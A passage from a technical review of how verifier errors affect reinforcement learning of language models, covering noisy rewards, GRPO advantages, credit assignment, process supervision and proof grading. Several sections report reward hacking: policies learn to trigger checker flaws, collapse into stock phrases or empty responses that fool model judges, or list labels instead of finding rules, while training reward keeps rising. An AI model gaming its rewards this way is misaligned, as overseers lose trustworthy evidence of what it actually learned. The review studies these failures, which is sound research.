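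Unit tests tend to err the other way, accepting wrong programs, because a program only has to work on the inputs the tests cover. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, eightyfold, models' pass@k scores fell by up to 19–29%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an automated search found a known-wrong fix that passed the tests. Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. When language models wrote new tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the time the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

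Language models that act as judges usually accept too many wrong answers. The survey reports that on MATH-500, a rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. An exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Adding more judges has limited benefit. A panel of nine frontier models was worth only about two independent votes because the models made such similar mistakes.

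Almost all of these rates come from fixed collections of responses, but a policy's responses change during training. One verifier without an answer key caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak model and only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If verifiers behave this way during training, feedback is worst on the problems that a strong policy still has to learn. Gupta and Joshi caution that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

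### How random errors shrink the learning signal

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong response with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, and that nothing else about the response affects its errors. A correct response then earns an average reward of 1 − b, and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

$$J = 1-a-b ,$$

which statisticians call Youden's index.

GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean. If a share c of the responses are correct, the mean is c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a on average, which simplifies to a + Jc. Subtracting it gives

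$$\text{correct: } (1-b)-(a+Jc)=J(1-c),\qquad \text{wrong: } a-(a+Jc)=-Jc .$$

With a perfect verifier, the two values would be 1 − c and −c. Random errors therefore multiply the average signal by J, which leaves its direction unchanged when J is positive. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the underlying relation between noisy and true rewards.

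For the rule checker on MATH-500, J is 1 − 0 − 0.104, or about 0.90. For the model judge, it is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50. If a quarter of the policy's responses are correct, about 55% of the responses the judge accepts are wrong. Training still moves in the right direction on average, because the judge is about two and a half times as likely to accept a correct response as a wrong one.

Checker errors also change the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. In the earlier example, where a quarter of responses were correct, the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses was 2.31 without checker errors. In a large group, the average gap is 2.15 with the rule checker and 1.01 with the judge, so the judge's errors cut the gap by slightly more than half.

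### Slower learning or none

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether such errors only slow learning down or also change where it ends. They treat the policy's responses to a prompt as either good or bad and derive an equation for p, the probability of a bad one:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

Here η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. One factor of p(1 − p) reflects how often good and bad responses appear together for comparison. The other reflects that a probability near 0 or 1 is hard to change.

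On the right-hand side, J is multiplied by a negative factor, so the sign of J determines whether bad responses become more or less common. They die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. Rad and colleagues conclude that a verifier with positive J leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect one, but takes longer to get there.

Solving the equation for the two MATH-500 verifiers shows roughly how much later. The table gives each time as a multiple of the time needed with perfect verdicts, for a prompt on which half of the responses are initially wrong.

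| | Perfect verifier | Rule checker | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0% | 0% | 33.6% |
| False negatives | 0% | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| J | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Time to cut wrong responses to 10% | 1 | 1.25 | 2.2 |
| Time to cut wrong responses to 1% | 1 | 2.1 | 4.2 |

False negatives make the delay grow as the policy improves. When nearly every response is correct and the checker makes no mistakes, the rewards in a group hardly vary. GRPO divides by their small standard deviation, which magnifies the update against the rare wrong response. Random rejections of correct responses keep the standard deviation up, so GRPO loses this magnification. Even a checker with a J of 0.90 can therefore make the last few errors on a problem slow to remove.

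Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs and corrupting the test verdicts at various rates. Over two passes through the training data, accuracy on unseen tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. According to Gupta and Joshi, however, the models trained at J = 0.3 had not caught up with the model trained on uncorrupted verdicts, which scored 20.8. They scored 16.0 when most of the wrong verdicts were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

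The standard deviation of the rewards could explain part of that last difference. If 20% of responses are correct, a verifier with 10% false positives and 60% false negatives produces a gap of 0.82 between the average advantages of correct and incorrect responses. Swapping the two rates reduces the gap to 0.63, although J is 0.3 in both cases. Most responses to hard problems are wrong, so false positives affect more responses than false negatives do and add more variation to the rewards.

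Noise can also lower final accuracy if training penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the rewards, which depends on J. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Some of this loss occurred because their setup did not limit the size of single updates in the usual way. Restoring the limit raised the score under noise by about 6 points in a short test.

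### Experiments that seem to disagree

Papers on noisy verdicts draw very different conclusions, but the losses they measure are closer together than their titles suggest. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports strong robustness to substantial noise, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for programming. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) argues that earlier claims of robustness are invalid.

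| Experiment | Model and task | Errors introduced | Loss compared with clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | rewards flipped on 40% of questions | 3.8 points |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, short Python programs | rewards flipped for 20% of groups | under 1 point |
| Plesner and colleagues | same | rewards flipped for 30% of groups | 2.0 points |
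| Plesner and colleagues | same | rewards flipped for 10% of single responses | 2.1 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | wrong answer keys for 10% of problems | 1.5 points |
| Zhu and Kang | same | wrong answer keys for all problems | 9.8 points |
| Zhu and Kang | five larger models, database queries | human errors in 62% of training examples | 5.7–12.1 points |

Gupta and Joshi report that in an experiment by Lv and colleagues, a model's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 75.85% with accurate rewards, and to 72.02% with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions. Flipping 40% of verdicts in both directions gives J = 0.2, so the theory predicts slow learning. At 50%, where J is zero, the model learned nothing. Even with accurate rewards, the model left 24% of the problems unsolved, and randomly flipping 40% of the verdicts added fewer than four percentage points to that.

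The result is weaker evidence for robustness than it looks, because the same team also tried rewarding the model for phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers. The model's score still peaked above 70%. Much of the improvement on this benchmark evidently did not require knowing which answers were correct, so wrong verdicts could not do much harm.

Plesner and colleagues used MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks with three unit tests each. Each time a prompt came up, they flipped all the test results for its whole group of responses with a fixed probability q. A flip negates every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is (1 − 2q) times the true one, or 0.6 times at q = 20%. The losses were small but uncertain. There were only 90 test problems, and at 20% noise the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

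Flipping the verdicts on single responses lowered scores more than flipping them for whole groups at the same rate. With 10% noise, the final score was 0.863 for single-response flips and 0.883 for whole-group flips, compared with 0.884 for clean training. One likely reason is that flipping every verdict in a group of eight correct responses leaves the rewards equal, so GRPO makes no update. Flipping each verdict with a 10% chance leaves at least one wrong verdict in 57% of such groups, and training then penalizes randomly chosen correct programs. There were few runs (two for the single-response setting), so the size of the difference is uncertain.

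Zhu and Kang studied wrong answer keys instead of random flips. An earlier project trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose keys were the model's own wrong answers, and came within five points of clean training on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these "wrong" keys and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original checker had treated equal expressions as different. They rechecked the whole dataset with GPT-5 Pro and other tools, removed 16.4% of it, and trained again. The gap on MATH-500 grew to 9.0 points.

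Unlike a random flip, a wrong answer key stays the same each time the question comes up. The checker rejects every correct response to that question, so b = 1 and J = −a, where a is the share of wrong responses that match the key. J is negative for that question throughout training, even if the average over the dataset is positive. For example, if half the keys are wrong with a = 0.3, and J = 1 on the other questions, the average J is 0.35.

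The second is that a flip rewards every wrong answer to a question, while a wrong key rewards only one. If that answer is a mistake the model already tends to make, training reinforces it. Zhu and Kang's model earned 149% more reward on its own wrong answers than on correct keys, which suggests that it could reproduce them very easily. Its responses became shorter, and with several tries per problem it scored up to 6.1 points below the base model. With a single try it did better than the base model, but no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

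The type of error and the choice of words each explain part of the disagreement. With half of the keys wrong, the loss on MATH-500 was slightly over 3 points, close to the 3.8 points that Lv and colleagues found with 40% flips and described as robustness. The models and methods differ, so the match may be partly accidental, but the two teams mostly agree on the size of the harm at these rates and disagree about whether to call it small.

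The database experiment is closer to what developers face, since nobody added the errors on purpose. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They corrected these by hand, with a second person checking each correction, and trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on both versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples. This is good evidence for the weak claim that better rewards remove some errors, and the models were much larger than those in most noise experiments.

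It also doesn't depend on Qwen alone, which is unusual. Of the 46 studies in the 2026 survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. This reliance on Qwen is a serious weakness, because random rewards have appeared to help one Qwen model, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the experiments by Lv and colleagues with only 30% of rewards flipped. J was 0.4 in that experiment, so the theory predicted slower learning but no collapse.

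### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any wrong response with a certain odd feature, and the policy produces this feature once in a thousand responses. The false-positive rate is about 0.1% and J is about 0.999, so the checker would be almost flawless if its errors were random. But responses with the feature always earn full reward. If the policy otherwise solves a quarter of its problems, the feature quadruples the expected reward, so training makes the feature more common.

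The false-positive rate then rises because the policy has changed, even though the checker is the same. Once every response has the feature, the checker accepts everything. J and every advantage are then zero, so the rewards would not lead the policy back to solving problems. Rad and colleagues note that both error rates can drift in this way during training, and that their equation gives only the direction at each moment.

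Egashira and colleagues, whose study Gupta and Joshi describe, planted such errors in a checker for generated arithmetic problems. With a clean checker, pass@1 reached 85.6%. It ended at 0.6% in the worst case, where the policy could easily trigger the error, and stalled at 64.3% with another trigger. A third trigger worked only half of the time, and the policy did not learn to use it because responses with that feature earned too little compared with others. The damage depended on the extra reward from a trigger multiplied by how often the policy produced it before training. Random errors mostly just delayed learning.

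The model that stalled at 64.3% is probably more worrying in practice than one that fails almost every problem, because the failure is harder to notice. When a model stops improving but its training reward keeps rising, training looks successful to anyone who watches only the reward.

Similar failures happen even when no one introduces them deliberately, especially with model judges. Some judges approve responses that contain no solution. Averaged over several kinds of such responses, a judge based on Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. In one training run against a susceptible judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock phrase. In another experiment, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. Newer judges may do better, although the survey found that larger judges were not reliably safer.

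Plesner and colleagues may have seen a milder version when they replaced the unit tests with model judges. The policy reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct programs, so the difference probably comes from the incorrect programs they accepted. The researchers ran each judge only once and did not identify what the policy was exploiting.

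A checker that follows fixed rules can also be exploited if it tests something easier than the intended task. On a benchmark for inferring logical rules, the checker tested only whether the model had labeled the examples correctly. Trained models learned to list the labels without finding a rule, a reasoning error that earned full reward. One model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks.

Not every false positive is exploitable, however. The original MBPP tests accept some wrong programs, which in one study raised the training reward by 8.37 points. Accuracy on unseen tasks changed by only 0.20 points, and the problem did not grow over 800 steps. Perhaps the policy has no general trick to learn, because a gap in one task's tests is little help on another task.

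### What repairs achieve

If developers know a checker's error rates, they can correct the rewards. The backward correction of Cai and colleagues replaces each noisy reward r with (r − a)/J. For the model judge on MATH-500, this gives an accepted response a reward of +1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. The average reward is then exactly 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. However, dividing by a small J magnifies the random variation in the rewards.

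The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate b. Rejected responses get a weight of b − 1 and accepted ones a weight of b, or −0.896 and +0.104 for the rule checker. The weights average zero over correct responses and −J over wrong ones, so on average training penalizes only the wrong ones. To estimate b, Cai and colleagues sent a random tenth of the rejected responses to a second, small model, TinyV, which can overturn a rejection.

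They compared four ways of training on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average pass@1.

| Model | Before training | Rule checker | Model judge | Rule checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
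| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Training with the plain rule checker gave better results than training with the model judge for every model, and the judge left the Llama model worse than before training. This fits the higher false-positive rates of judges. Allowing appeals to TinyV corrected some false negatives but lowered the scores of three models, perhaps because TinyV also overturned some correct rejections. Adding the forward correction gave the best result for every model, 1.4 to 2.4 points above the rule checker alone.

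Knowing the error rate may not have produced this gain. The forward weights equal the ordinary reward minus a constant, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a constant does not change the average update in the idealized theory. GRPO's usual normalization would cancel both corrections, so they bypassed it, and some of the benefit could come from that change. Scores also varied little in their tests when they gave the forward method a wrong estimate of b.

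The corrections did best on noise the researchers had added themselves. In one test, the verifier's false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and its false-positive rate was 20% for all of them. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3 to 17.6, although J was positive for both kinds of format. The backward correction raised the score to 31.2, and the forward correction raised it to 31.9. Noisy rewards could also damage abilities outside mathematics. Uncorrected training lowered the Llama model's accuracy on a set of school science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%, while training on clean rewards left it at 73.9%.

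Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO when half of the answer keys were wrong, even though they gave it the true noise rates. Four other algorithms designed to make training more stable did no better. On the database task, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on corrected examples. The forward correction uses one error rate for all questions, so it cannot identify which keys are wrong.

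A second verifier can catch errors on individual responses, but this improves the trained model only modestly. The gain of about 2.6 points in Xu's study, mentioned earlier, came from consulting TinyV on every rejection, which made each training step take 6% longer. Gupta and Joshi report that following a rule checker with a model-based verifier added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. xVerify, a trained verifier, judges answers far more accurately than a widely used rule checker, but replacing that checker with xVerify improved the policy by only 0.8 points. On these tasks, rejecting correct answers seems to account for only a small share of the remaining errors.

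Correcting the answer keys brought larger gains, such as the 5.7 to 12.1 points on database queries, but it is slow. Zhu and Kang needed two people for each of 600 examples, and sometimes a third to settle a disagreement. For mathematics, they used GPT-5 Pro only to discard keys that might be right. This is easier than finding the right answer, because a mistake only makes the dataset smaller.

Checker errors that a policy can trigger are the hardest to repair. Only seven of the studies in the survey tested a defense during training, each on one task or a few models. In one of them, researchers retrained a judge on the responses that had fooled it. False positives fell from an average of 655 per run to 42, and none of the collapses recurred. But a new search found other responses that fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the flawed checker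 with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker every tenth step meant that training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

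## One verdict for a whole chain of steps

A checker can judge every final answer correctly and still give poor guidance. A model may write thousands of tokens and abandon several approaches before it answers, and GRPO rewards or penalizes all those tokens alike. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result.

Suppose a model solves the equation 3(x − 2) = 2x + 1 like this:

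1. Expand the bracket: 3x + 6 = 2x + 1.
2. Subtract 2x from both sides: x + 6 = 1.
3. Move the 6 to the other side: x = 1 + 6 = 7.

The first line should have −6, because 3 × (−2) = −6. The last line should subtract 6 from 1, which would give −5. The two sign errors cancel, and 7 is the right answer. If this is one of two correct responses in a group of eight, every token in it gets an advantage of +1.73, including both wrong signs. Another response might expand the bracket correctly and then make a mistake in its last line. All of its tokens get an advantage of −0.58, so training discourages the correct expansion.

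Andrej Karpathy made this complaint in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his example, a model attempts a problem a hundred times and reaches the right answer three times. Reinforcement learning then makes every token of those three attempts more likely, including any wrong steps. He compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw". Karpathy thinks a person would review which parts of their solution went well, and he sees no equivalent in current training. He still considers reinforcement learning much better than the imitation learning that came before it. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports that he expects its use to keep growing, although he finds reward functions unreliable and easy to game.

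Karpathy is right about any single response, but it doesn't follow that wrong turns become more common over many responses. Suppose a certain wrong turn occurs in 30% of successful responses and 60% of failed ones. With two successes in a group of eight, the average push on it is

$$0.25\times0.30\times1.73-0.75\times0.60\times0.58\approx-0.13 ,$$

so training makes it rarer. Karpathy himself calls the problem noise, and noise averages out with enough attempts. Averaging does not remove a bad step that is as common in successes as in failures. For example, a model might check a few small cases and assume that the pattern continues. On problems where the pattern does continue, this habit earns as much reward as a proof.

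### How much information a verdict carries

Patel's version of the complaint, in the same interview, is that the model has to learn everything from one final bit. A bit is the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss, and a right-or-wrong verdict carries a full bit only if both results are equally likely. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a verdict carries on average

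$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Showing the model the correct answer would provide −log₂ p bits, assuming that there is only one correct answer to write. At p = 0.01, a success is worth 6.6 bits, the same as seeing the answer, but it happens only once in a hundred tries. Each of the 99 failures is worth about 0.014 bits, because the model was almost certain to fail anyway. The average is 0.08 bits.

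| Chance of solving the problem | Bits per verdict | Bits from seeing the answer | Groups of eight with both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 57% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8% |

The last column, 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, is the share of groups from which GRPO can learn anything. That share is low on hard problems, and larger groups don't solve this. At a pass rate of 1%, 47% of groups of 64 responses would contain a success, but each group would take eight times as much compute to sample.

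A weak model would also spend most of its training at low pass rates. A model that starts with one success in 100,000 tries has to improve a thousandfold to reach 1%. If each tenfold improvement takes about as much computation as the last, most of the computation goes into the range where verdicts carry almost no information. Developers avoid much of this computation by starting from a strong pretrained model and choosing problems that it can sometimes solve.

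The philosopher Toby Ord extends the argument to long tasks in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that for most of pretraining, a model gains up to about 3 bits from each token. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote around 12,000 tokens per competition problem, so a verdict on its answer gave less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that a model writes a million tokens per verdict. By his figures, reinforcement learning provides less information per token than pretraining by a factor of at least 30,000 on the competition problems and 3 million on the software tasks.

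Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. He adds that scores for partial success could carry more than one bit, and that much of the information in pretraining text is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He suspects that reinforcement learning's inefficiency mainly limits breadth, so that models become very good at the tasks developers train them on but improve less at others.

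A model may need very little information from its rewards. Rahman and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on eight mathematics problems, and its score on MATH-500 rose by almost 30 points. However many verdicts the model received, they could not contain more information about the answers than the answer key, which holds at most about 106 bits for eight answers of up to four digits. The model must have learned nearly everything it needed in pretraining, and the rewards only helped it use what it had learned.

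This reply is weaker for invalid steps. An answer key provides information about which steps are valid only to the extent that valid steps lead to correct answers more often.

### Whether sparse feedback is poor feedback

The errors a model still makes after training can count for or against the claim that feedback quality limits reasoning, depending on what "quality" means. If it means accuracy alone, a perfect answer key is high-quality feedback, and any remaining errors count against the claim. If it also includes detail, the same errors may support the claim, because a single verdict on a long response gives little detail even when it is accurate.

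The number of bits per verdict is a poor measure of a verifier's quality because it also depends on the policy. The model judge from the earlier comparison accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Each of its verdicts carries about 0.20 bits of information about correctness when the policy solves half its problems. A perfect answer key carries only 0.08 bits per verdict when the policy solves 1% of its problems. The key's figure is lower because the policy is weaker, not because the key is a worse verifier.

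A more useful test is whether more detailed verdicts on the same responses would have improved the policy more. For a wrong solution of twenty steps, identifying the first mistake provides log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, if each position is equally likely. By this test, poor feedback is a partial cause of some failures that seemed to result entirely from the model's limitations. When all eight responses fail, an answer key provides no learning signal, but a step-by-step grader could reward the response that got furthest. If none of the eight contains a useful step, more detailed feedback would not help.

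### The first tests of step-by-step feedback

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first broad comparison of feedback on answers (outcome supervision) and feedback on steps (process supervision). The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They reported the share of wrong final answers separately from trace error, the share of solutions with a right answer in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

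Process supervision came from human solutions that the model imitated and from human labels on individual steps. For reinforcement learning, the team repeatedly sampled solutions, selected good ones and fine-tuned the model on them. At test time, they sampled 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Training | Choice among the 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
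|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on right answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Imitation of human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Reinforcement on right answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Reinforcement on an outcome reward model's scores | outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement on an outcome reward model's scores | outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) |
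| Imitation, then reinforcement on a process reward model's scores | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

In the first two rows, the models make nearly the same number of final-answer errors, but the model that learned only from right answers makes many more errors in its steps. A benchmark that checks only final answers would not show this difference. The difference is uncertain, though, because the ranges overlap. The low end of each range counts only solutions that both raters faulted, and the high end counts those that either faulted.

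The fourth row is more surprising. An outcome reward model learns to predict, from the text of a solution, whether the final answer will be right. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the answer labels used to train it. Perhaps it is easier for a model to recognize sound arithmetic than to predict when bad arithmetic happens to give the right number. Reinforcing solutions that this model scored highly, rather than any solution with a right answer, cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any human labels on steps. The researchers caution that this may be specific to GSM8K.

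OpenAI tried process supervision on harder problems the following year. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with twenty steps, each 99% likely to be correct, scores 0.82.

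The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a set of MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, it picked the right answer 72.9% of the time. An outcome reward model did so 63.8% of the time, and majority voting 61.3%. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of step labels.

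A smaller experiment isolated the effect of more detailed labels. Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model in place of human labelers and trained small reward models on identical solutions with different labels. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from the large model than when they came from checking the final answer, because the large model could reject a right answer reached by wrong reasoning. Labeling each step up to the first mistake worked better still. Since the same large model provided both kinds of label, this further improvement must have come from the added detail, not greater accuracy.

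This is good evidence that step labels produce better reward models, but Lightman and colleagues never used them to train a policy. They also measured success by final answers, so the study does not show how often the chosen solutions contained invalid steps.

### Whether rewarding answers also improves the reasoning

Outcome rewards could improve the steps without anyone checking them, because valid reasoning reaches right answers more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Let α be the chance that a response with valid reasoning has the right answer, β the same chance for invalid reasoning, and v the share of responses with valid reasoning. In a large group, the average GRPO advantages are

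$$\text{valid: }\frac{(1-v)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \text{invalid: }\frac{-v(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore favors valid reasoning whenever α is greater than β. This matches the earlier result for noisy verifiers. As a check on reasoning, an answer key has a false-positive rate of β and a false-negative rate of 1 − α, so Youden's index J is α − β.

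Suppose valid reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9), invalid reasoning does so 20% of the time (β = 0.2), and 30% of responses have valid reasoning (v = 0.3). Valid reasoning then gets an average advantage of about +1.00, and invalid reasoning gets −0.43. But 34% of the responses with right answers have invalid reasoning, and each of these gets +1.20. Training therefore improves the reasoning on average but also reinforces many solutions with invalid reasoning.

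The theorem treats all invalid reasoning alike, although some kinds lead to the right answer much more often than others. If a shortcut gives the right answer 95% of the time and careful reasoning 90% of the time, training favors the shortcut. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that outcome rewards can reinforce wrong reasoning when biases from pretraining happen to produce right answers.

To test the theory, they compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), counts a success only if at least one of K responses has both a right answer and valid reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, checking each response several times. On the American competition problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead on this measure for every K up to 1,024, but the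 base model caught up when only answers counted. The trained model's advantage in valid reasoning was much less clear on MATH-500 and another easy test, and it showed no improvement on a set with many physics problems.

The evidence depends on how reliable the judge was. The team manually checked some of the judge's verdicts on hard problems. But reinforcement learning also changes how a model writes, and a judge biased toward detailed explanations could overstate the improvement.

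Wen and colleagues also tracked the model's reasoning during their own training run. The share of right answers with valid reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still had flawed reasoning. An outcome reward can't correct those flaws in a group where every answer is right, even if its verdicts on the answers are perfectly accurate.

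A similar indirect effect may help models that judge solutions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model to predict whether a solution is correct while rewarding only the final prediction. The model also became better at judging individual steps in its written reasoning. The argument rests on the assumptions that the validity of the steps determines the outcome and that the model has to reason about the steps to predict it. The first assumption fails where bad steps often lead to right answers.

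### Grading proofs instead of answers

Another option is to keep one verdict per response but base it on the reasoning. DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs, which usually have no final number to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models rewarded for correct final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

The DeepSeek team first trained a verifier to grade proofs 1 if they were rigorous, 0.5 if they were mostly sound with small gaps, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs, and the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematician's grade and s′ is the verifier's.

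Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks for correctly giving a bad proof a score of 0, even if it criticized mistakes that were not there. The team asked experts to grade the verifier's criticisms, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. The verifier's reward then depended on the quality of its criticisms as well as its grade. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself assigned these scores, which may be too high.

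The policy had to write a proof and then assess it. If the meta-verifier gives the assessment full marks for quality, the policy's reward is

$$0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|),$$

where s is now the verifier's grade and s′ the policy's own. A rigorous proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A fundamentally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the policy admits the flaw and nothing if it claims that the proof is rigorous. Training thus discourages unsupported confidence as well as invalid proofs.

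As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The team ran the verifier many times on each new proof, used the meta-verifier to check the flaws it reported, and trained the verifier on the resulting grades. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic grades agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these results. The model used far more computation than a single attempt, starting with 64 proofs per problem, running 64 checks on each, and revising the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The team also reported that the model wrote better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but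 their own verifier graded that comparison.

These results show that a model can learn to write proofs that satisfy experts, even when another model provides the rewards. They don't show how much better the proof grades worked than answer checks, because the experiments had no matching model trained only on final answers. The credit assignment problem remains, since each proof gets a single grade.

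### Rewarding the steps before the first mistake

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a team that included researchers at Tencent AI Lab, changed how detailed the feedback was more directly. They examined 3,000 wrong solutions from training and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first mistake. On average, the first mistake came about a third of the way through. Ordinary GRPO discourages those correct steps along with the rest of the solution.

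In a small test, the team kept the correct opening steps of failed solutions to 30 AIME problems and had the model continue from them. For eight problems on which all 32 original attempts had failed, at least one continuation succeeded. However, the model continued each failed solution 32 times, which gave it up to 1,024 more tries per problem, and some of the successes may be due to the extra tries. A fairer test would have compared the continuations with 1,024 attempts from scratch.

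Their training method uses a process reward model only to find the first mistake in a wrong solution. Tokens before that mistake get 0.5, tokens in a fully correct solution get 1, and all others get 0. The method then subtracts the group average. Suppose all eight responses in a group fail, but four of them are correct for the first half. With GRPO, this group would provide no training signal. With their method, the group average is 0.125, so tokens in the correct halves get +0.375 and all others get −0.125.

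Liu and colleagues study an idealized tree of reasoning steps, H steps deep, in which correct paths are rare. They prove that learning from final verdicts takes on the order of 2^H/H samples, while learning with rewards for good openings takes on the order of H. For twenty steps, that is roughly 52,000 samples against 20, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The measured gains were far smaller. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics tests. "Mixed" means adding the process reward model's average step score to the answer reward.

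| Model | Before training | GRPO | Mixed | Good openings rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

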